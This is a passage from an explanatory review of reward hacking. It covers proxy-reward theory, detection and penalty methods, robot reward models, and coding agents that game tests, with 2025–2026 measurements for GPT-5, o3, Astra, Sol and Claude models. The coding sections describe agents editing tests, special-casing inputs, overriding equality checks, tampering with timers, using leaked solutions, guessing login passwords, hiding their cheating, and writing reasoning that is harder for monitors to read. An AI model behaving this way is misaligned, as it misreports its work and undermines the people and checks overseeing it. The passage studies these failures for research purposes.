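Designers might hope to avoid all this by choosing a proxy that cannot be hacked. Skalse and colleagues, who call a proxy unhackable if gaining proxy reward can never cost true reward, proved that such proxies hardly exist. Call a reward trivial if it gives every policy the same total, and call two rewards equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Their main theorem is:

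*If the set of available policies contains an open set, any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable with respect to each other are equivalent.*

A set of policies contains an open set if, around at least one of its policies, every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set. This is true of the set of all policies that choose actions at random with adjustable probabilities. It is also true of the set of policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, so ignoring bad policies does not help.

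The proof relies on the fact that a policy's expected total is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy is expected to do so, with later visits discounted. If two rewards put different relative weights on these visits, some small shift in the visits raises the total for one reward and lowers it for the other. An open set leaves room for small shifts in every direction, including this one.

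Skalse's team gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, and the proxy leaves out the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or does not, this proxy is unhackable, because gaining a point on it outweighs or cancels the loss of the kitchen. Probabilities change that:

| Chance of cleaning attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy reward | True reward |
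|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The theorem means that designers cannot guarantee safety by choosing a simplified proxy carefully. It shows that a bad change of policy exists, but training on the proxy may not find it. The theorem also covers behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training is unlikely to discover. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and four of Pan's nine proxies did no harm as the networks grew.

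Skalse's team argued that when there are only finitely many policies to choose from, there is always a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With just two policies, for instance, a non-trivial proxy can only match the true ranking or reverse it. The finite result is of limited use for neural networks, because their action probabilities can vary almost continuously. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must restrict the available policies, limit the optimisation or avoid relying on rewards, and should validate any policy before using it.

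### Comparing a new policy with a trusted one

Pan's team tried to detect reward hacking without measuring the true reward. Their detectors start from a trusted policy that people have checked and found acceptable, but not necessarily the best. It is usually a small network, such as the single layer of four units used for the ramp task with the average-speed proxy.

The new policy drives, and every ten steps the detector compares the two policies' action probabilities in the situation the new policy has reached. One measure of the difference is

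H = ½ Σ (√p(a) − √q(a))²

where p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities that the new and trusted policies take action a. H is 0 if the policies agree and 1 if they have no action in common. If the new policy brakes with probability 0.9 and the trusted one with probability 0.1, H is 0.4. The detector scores the policy by the average of H over a run or by its range, the gap between its highest and lowest values. A third detector averages a different measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

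The table lists each detector's AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random problematic policy higher than a random acceptable one. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Task and error | Problematic policies | Jensen-Shannon, average | H, average | H, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, weights | 7 of 10 | 81% | 81% | 76% |
| Merge, scope | 9 of 16 | 75% | 75% | 57% |
| Merge, concept | 7 of 23 | 53% | 55% | 71% |
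| Bottleneck, weights | 9 of 12 | 89% | 89% | 74% |
| COVID, concept | 6 of 13 | 45% | 60% | 88% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, and both averages were close to guessing on the ramp task with the average-speed proxy. No detector was best on every task, so a developer facing a new task would not know which to use. The scores are also imprecise, because seven problematic and three acceptable policies give only 21 pairs to compare. A score of 81% means the detector ordered 17 of them correctly. One of the researchers labelled the policies and left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made the test easier than real use.

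A more basic difficulty is that a policy must act differently from the trusted one to improve on it, so a difference is not necessarily harmful. Small differences can also add up. In the diabetes task, Laidlaw's team shows a policy that usually gives only slightly less insulin than the trusted one but leaves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

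Developers can also build the comparison into training by penalising a policy for departing from a trusted one. Laidlaw and colleagues call the trusted policy the base policy and define reward hacking relative to it. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters, and hacking occurs if training on the proxy produces a policy that gets less true reward than the base policy. Average speed correlates with the true reward under ordinary driving, when fast traffic usually means short commutes. The correlation breaks down when cars park on the ramp, which human drivers rarely do.

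Their method maximises

J_proxy(π) − λ√χ², where χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ_base(s, a) − 1

Here μ(s, a) is the share of time the policy spends taking action a in situation s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the base policy spends 1% of its time stopped on the ramp, √χ² is about 0.1 for a policy that spends 2% of its time there and about 4.9 for one that spends 50%. The penalty therefore barely affects small changes but rises steeply for behaviour the base policy almost never shows.

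| Traffic policy | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Base policy, modelled on human drivers | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Penalty on different actions only | −1.29 |
| Penalty on different situations and actions | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

The full penalty prevented the collapse and achieved 84% of the improvement from training on the true reward. However, the team picked the best λ for each method by measuring the true reward. In the COVID task, even the best version gained only about a fifth of the possible improvement. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) explains why this can happen. If the best policy behaves very differently from the trusted one, a penalty strong enough to stop the hacking also blocks the improvement.

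*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains policies for the worst of all the rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy under the base policy. Across five environments, these policies did better than Laidlaw's under the worst such reward. The developer still has to choose the correlation, and the guarantee covers only policies that stay within situations the base policy sometimes visits.

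Early stopping limits the training instead. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats rewards as directions and assumes that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below a known limit. Training stops just before any reward within that limit would start to fall. This protects against the worst case, but most of the other possible rewards would still be rising at that point, so stopping may forgo further gains in the true reward. In Riverraid, where both rewards rose before they diverged, a well-timed stop would have helped. Timing it without access to the true reward requires a good estimate of the angle.

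### Repairing the reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's proxy reward and learn a correction to it. They train a policy on the proxy, pair its runs with runs from a reference policy, and ask which run in each pair is better. If the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the correction mainly lowers the reward for the worse run instead of raising it for the better one. They then retrain the policy and repeat the process. In the traffic task, the correction would lower the reward for runs in which cars park on the ramp.

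The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy in all four test environments. In the traffic task, the method's advantage over rival methods was not statistically significant. Training for longer on the repaired reward did no harm in the traffic and COVID tasks but eventually made the diabetes policy worse. A program that used the true reward supplied the preferences, so the experiments did not test how well the method works with human judgments.

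### Robots that open the wrong drawer

Many robotics developers now get the reward from a model that watches video of the robot, which can bring back the grasping problem of 2017. In *RoboReward* (2026), Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot that was holding a toy monkey above a towel without clearly having put it down, and 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed. In an assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the predicted reward rose throughout training, although the robot never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found that general-purpose models such as GPT-5 failed as robot rewards mainly through reward hacking. A model specialised for providing rewards more often failed because its signal was too weak to learn from.

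Reward hacking can also occur while the robot is getting better at its task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a reward model called Robometer to train a policy to open the middle one of several drawers. The success rate in simulation rose from 17% to 27%, but the share of runs in which the robot failed and opened the upper drawer instead rose from 14% to 25%. Tracking only the success rate would have missed this second increase. The team then ran the policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each row below.

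| Policy on the real arm | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on corrected Robometer | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Before training, Robometer gave an average score of 0.64 to successes, 0.61 to wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 to all runs together. If training penalizes departures from the original policy, the ideal result multiplies the probability of each run by e^(r/β), where r is the run's score and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Giving every run the average score for its outcome and setting β to 0.5 yields 30% successes and 23% wrong-drawer failures, close to what the team measured. Both outcomes become more common because both score far above the average run. A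 stronger penalty only slows the change, and Luo's team found that wrong-drawer failures kept becoming more common as the policy moved further from its starting point.

This suggests a check that developers can run before training. They run the original policy a few hundred times, label the outcomes, and see whether wrong-object runs score above the runs they would replace. The check was right in all nine of the team's studies, seven of which tested predictions made in advance. In one cube-stacking task, it identified the only one of three layouts in which training on Robometer made the robot stack the wrong cube more often, raising the rate from 20% to 69%.

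The team's correction returns every object the instruction did not mention to its original place in the simulator, replays the end of each run, and scores the new images. Opening the wrong drawer therefore earns nothing. In the stacking layout, the correction eliminated wrong-cube stacks and raised the success rate from 19% to 82%. It needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can move the objects back, so the team trained the corrected policies in simulation before running them on the real arm.

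## Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs programs to carry out a software task. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning, and the reward usually comes from automatic tests, short programs that compare the code's output with the expected output. An agent can earn this reward without doing the task. In 2025, researchers altered the tests for 349 tasks so that no correct solution could pass, and OpenAI's GPT-5 still passed the tests for more than half of the tasks. Models released in September 2026 show less reward hacking by several measures, but not all.

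### Tests as a reward

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a small version of this training. The researchers took hard problems from programming competitions and turned each problem's examples into at most ten tests of a single function. The model writes the function, and a program runs the tests. The reward combines the test result with a score for formatting the reasoning correctly.

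The training method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts. An attempt with reward r gets the advantage

A = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose passing earns 1, failing earns 0, and the model makes eight attempts. If four pass, each of those has an advantage of 1. If seven honest attempts fail and one passes by a trick, the trick has an advantage of about 2.6. A successful trick therefore gets the strongest push on hard problems, where honest attempts rarely earn anything.

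The test suite is a proxy reward because it checks only a few inputs, while the user wants code that works on every input. Suppose the task is to write a function that determines whether a whole number from 1 to 1,000 is prime. Five of the ten tests use primes, and one checks that 1 is not prime.

| Program | Tests passed | Reward if all must pass | Correct answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
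| Real method that wrongly counts 1 as prime | 9 | 0 | 999 |
| List of the five tested primes, with "not prime" for everything else | 10 | 1 | 837 |

The worse program gets the reward, so the test suite is hackable as Skalse and colleagues define the term. Extra tests would defeat this list, but an agent that can see them can write a longer one.

### Fitting the tests or changing the scoring

The list of primes is an answer fitted to the visible tests. An agent can also interfere with the scoring, for example by editing a test that the user told it not to change. Some agents look for a copy of the solution that somebody has left where they can access it.

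In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported such behaviour on RE-Bench, its set of research engineering tasks. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* recounts that some models, especially OpenAI's o3, often exploited the scoring environment instead of doing the intended work. The most hackable task was to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. When the score depends on a measured time, an agent can improve it by tampering with the clock instead of speeding up the script, and METR caught models doing this.

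### Tests that contradict the task

It can be hard to tell a hack from a clumsy but honest solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making the tests contradict the written task. It uses 103 programming puzzles from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and 349 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench, which draws on real open-source projects. The "one-off" version of each task changes the expected answer in one test. The "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing test.

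The team instructed the agent to follow the written task, to stop and explain if the tests contradicted it, and not to modify the tests, so any agent that passed had broken the instructions. Because a language model wrote the altered tests, the team checked the bug-fixing tasks by running each project's accepted fix and an empty fix. They discarded a task if either fix passed, which removed 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones.

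GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off bug-fixing tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. More capable models generally hacked more often, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 hacked less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models hacked most on tasks whose original versions were easy, so hacking was not just a last resort on difficult work. They may need to understand the code before they can find even a shortcut.

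The methods differed by developer. On the conflicting bug-fixing tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their hacks. GPT-5 and o3 also recognised particular tests and gave them special answers, made the code return different results for the same input, or changed what counts as "equal" so that a comparison always succeeded.

Small changes to the set-up had large effects on the conflicting versions:

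| Change | Tasks | Model | Hacks before | Hacks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest instructions replace loose ones | Puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strictest instructions replace loose ones | Puzzles | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Strict instructions replace loose ones | Bug fixes | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instructions replace loose ones | Bug fixes | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Agent may stop and ask for a person | Bug fixes | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
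| Agent may stop and ask for a person | Bug fixes | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop reduced hacking much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the pass rate on the original, possible tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the average hacking rate from 33% to 38%.

### Hidden tests and planted answers

Hidden tests work like a held-out set. If a program is right on a fraction q of all inputs, it passes m randomly chosen hidden tests with probability qᵐ. With 20 hidden tests, the list of primes passes about 3% of the time (0.837²⁰), and the nearly correct program passes about 98% of the time (0.999²⁰).

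When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, hacking fell almost to zero. The few remaining passes mostly came from code written broadly enough to allow for unexpected tests, so they were not clear cases of hacking. But hiding the tests also reduced success on the original tasks, presumably because the agents could no longer check their work. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored that success, but they could still hack in ways that didn't involve editing the tests.

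Hidden tests must also be kept where agents cannot access them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) deliberately places the solution and the held-out tests where an agent could find them, and records whether it opens them. Every case it flags is a real access, but the method misses all other kinds of hack, so its rates are lower bounds on the true rate of hacking.

### People and automated reviewers

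People can confirm suspected hacks by inspecting them. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy*, the researchers inspected 400 submissions that their automatic rule had labelled as hacks, and all 400 were hacks. If the sample is representative, they can be 95% confident that the rule is right about more than 99% of the submissions it labels as hacks. The check does not measure how many hacks the rule misses.

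Language models are cheaper reviewers. Zhong's team gave two Claude models the records of successful runs to check for hacks. They caught 86–89% of hacks on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the bug-fixing tasks. In one missed case, the task was to stop using outdated setting names, but the altered test passed only if the outdated setting took precedence. The agent gave it precedence and called this "backward compatibility", and the reviewer accepted the explanation.

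### Reading the model's reasoning

Most current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can search that reasoning for signs of a hack. METR's *June-August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes tests in which models received clues to the answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it.

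More recent evidence is less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's, mainly because it is shorter and often omits the evidence a monitor needs. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing a constraint.

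Astra can also change how it reasons on request. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules while reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was roughly 1,000 tokens (word fragments) long, Astra followed the rules in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning for a complex task inside unrelated text, so a hack that needs a lot of planning should still be visible. Penalising a model for reasoning that a monitor has flagged can make its later reasoning less informative.

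### Rates in 2026

In June 2026, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. Sol sometimes used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*.

The cheating made Sol's ability almost impossible to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports a time horizon for Sol of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers neither figure reliable.

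The two main sources on later models are the developers' own reports, both from September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI's card covers GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | What the developer measured | Rate | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | Coding episodes in training in which cheating earned reward | 0.06% | 0.12–0.44% |
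| Mythos 5.1 | Training episodes with an attempt to cheat | about 20% | up to 28% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Reward hacking on unfamiliar computer-use tasks | about 15% | – |
| Mythos 5.1 | Used a leaked solution without telling the user | 70.1% | Opus 5 higher, Mythos 5 similar |
| GPT-6 Astra | Attacked a planted target outside its task | 0% | 55.4% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Less serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work, including reward hacking | 13.6% | 19.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
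| GPT-6 Astra | Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 0.063% | 0.135% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

The rates measure different things, so they do not show which company's model hacks more. The 0.06% covers only rewarded cheating that an automated reviewer recognised. At that rate, a million training episodes would still include 600 rewarded hacks. The 70.1% comes from coding tasks in which the solution was already in the files. Using that solution may be reasonable, and Anthropic measures whether the model tells the user.

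OpenAI's planted-target test resembles ImpossibleBench. The agent is given an extremely difficult or impossible hacking exercise in which it must retrieve a secret from one system. A second copy of the secret sits in surrounding equipment that the agent has no permission to attack. Astra never attacked that equipment, and solved the real exercise 1.3% of the time. (OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Sol's rate as 48.2% instead of the card's 55.4%.) OpenAI penalised cheating in other training tasks but did not train on this one, so the result is some evidence that the training generalised. The test covers a narrow part of the problem because it contains only two kinds of planted target.

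### Hacks that spread beyond training

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to hack rewards in training also misbehaved in other settings. The company's 2026 card describes a related problem in the training of a released model. A few tasks required the model to operate a computer with a login screen but didn't provide a password. Guessing a common password or creating a new access key let the model continue and collect the reward.

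Anthropic noticed this during training and built new tasks with a login screen to see how far the behavior generalized. Mythos 5.1 tried to guess the login details in every run, and in about 20% of runs it tampered more seriously with the system. Every other released Claude model in the test also guessed. The test had no comparison model that was never trained on such tasks, so it cannot show how much of the guessing came from the faulty rewards.

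An audit then found that around half of the computer-use training environments either rewarded hacking or were vulnerable to it. Anthropic withdrew those environments from future training until it could improve them. It had checked new environments for loopholes beforehand, but the older models it used were too weak to find some of the loopholes. Similarly, the behaviour of Pan and colleagues' small traffic networks was a poor guide to that of larger ones. Anthropic has since found that weaker models find more of the loopholes when given much more computing time and suitable instructions.

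### Learned reward-seeking or a misread request

An agent that games a test may have learned in training to pursue whatever the scorer rewards, or it may have misread the request. People who supply tests usually want the code to pass them, so when a test and the task description disagree, it is not obvious that the agent should follow the description.

The effect of clearer instructions supports the second explanation. GPT-5's fall from 92% to 1% on the puzzles is hard to explain if it would do anything to pass the tests. OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding mostly to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively, as if everything not forbidden were allowed. An experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute, described in OpenAI's card, fits this account. In simulated security exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet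 access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

Other results are harder to explain as misreadings. GPT-5 still hacked 54% of the conflicting bug-fixing tasks under strict instructions. In the UK experiment, testers examined a subset of runs and found that Astra's reasoning considered the limits of the exercise in every one, yet it often went on to exceed them. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives its hacking rate on impossible coding problems as 37.5% without a warning and 20% with one. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, the hacking rate on impossible computer-use tasks was higher with a warning (31.6%) than without one (24%).

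Concealment is stronger evidence against a misunderstanding, because an agent that merely misread its instructions would have no reason to hide what it did. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hide its cheating. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes an internal OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to use particular software and then added code to erase the evidence.

Models also reason about being scored. During training, Mythos 5.1 referred to a grader in most long coding episodes, even though its instructions had not mentioned one. The rate was already high when reinforcement learning began and hardly rose afterwards. Anthropic thinks most of these episodes involved no attempt to game the grader.

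Both explanations can be true. If training has repeatedly rewarded passing tests, a model may learn to interpret "fix this bug" as "make the tests pass". Clearer instructions would then help, as they did with GPT-5, without removing the habit. A better experiment would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, with loopholes available to only one copy, and compare them under unambiguous instructions.

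### Frequent, cheap and repeatable

These failures are far easier to study than those of vehicles. Kalra and Paddock's road test takes 275 million miles, while running GPT-5 on 349 coding tasks is enough to estimate its 54% hacking rate to within about five percentage points. The computer records every edit, nobody gets hurt, and researchers can change one sentence of the instructions and restart the agent from the same files.

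Coding agents also have more ways to hack than driving policies do. A coding agent often works on the same computer as its tests and has permission to edit files there. A driving policy can only steer, accelerate and brake, so it cannot rewrite the program that calculates its reward.

Coding agents may recognise that they are being tested. Snorkel AI (2026), which runs a benchmark of software tasks, found signs of this in 49% of trials with Claude Fable 5 and 16.7% with Claude Opus 4.8. These signs tended to accompany a search for leaked solutions, so a benchmark may overstate how often an agent hacks in ordinary work. It could also understate the rate if an agent behaves better when it suspects a test. In OpenAI's simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI excluded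 every task on which either model showed such awareness, so its improvement there does not seem to come from openly recognising the test.
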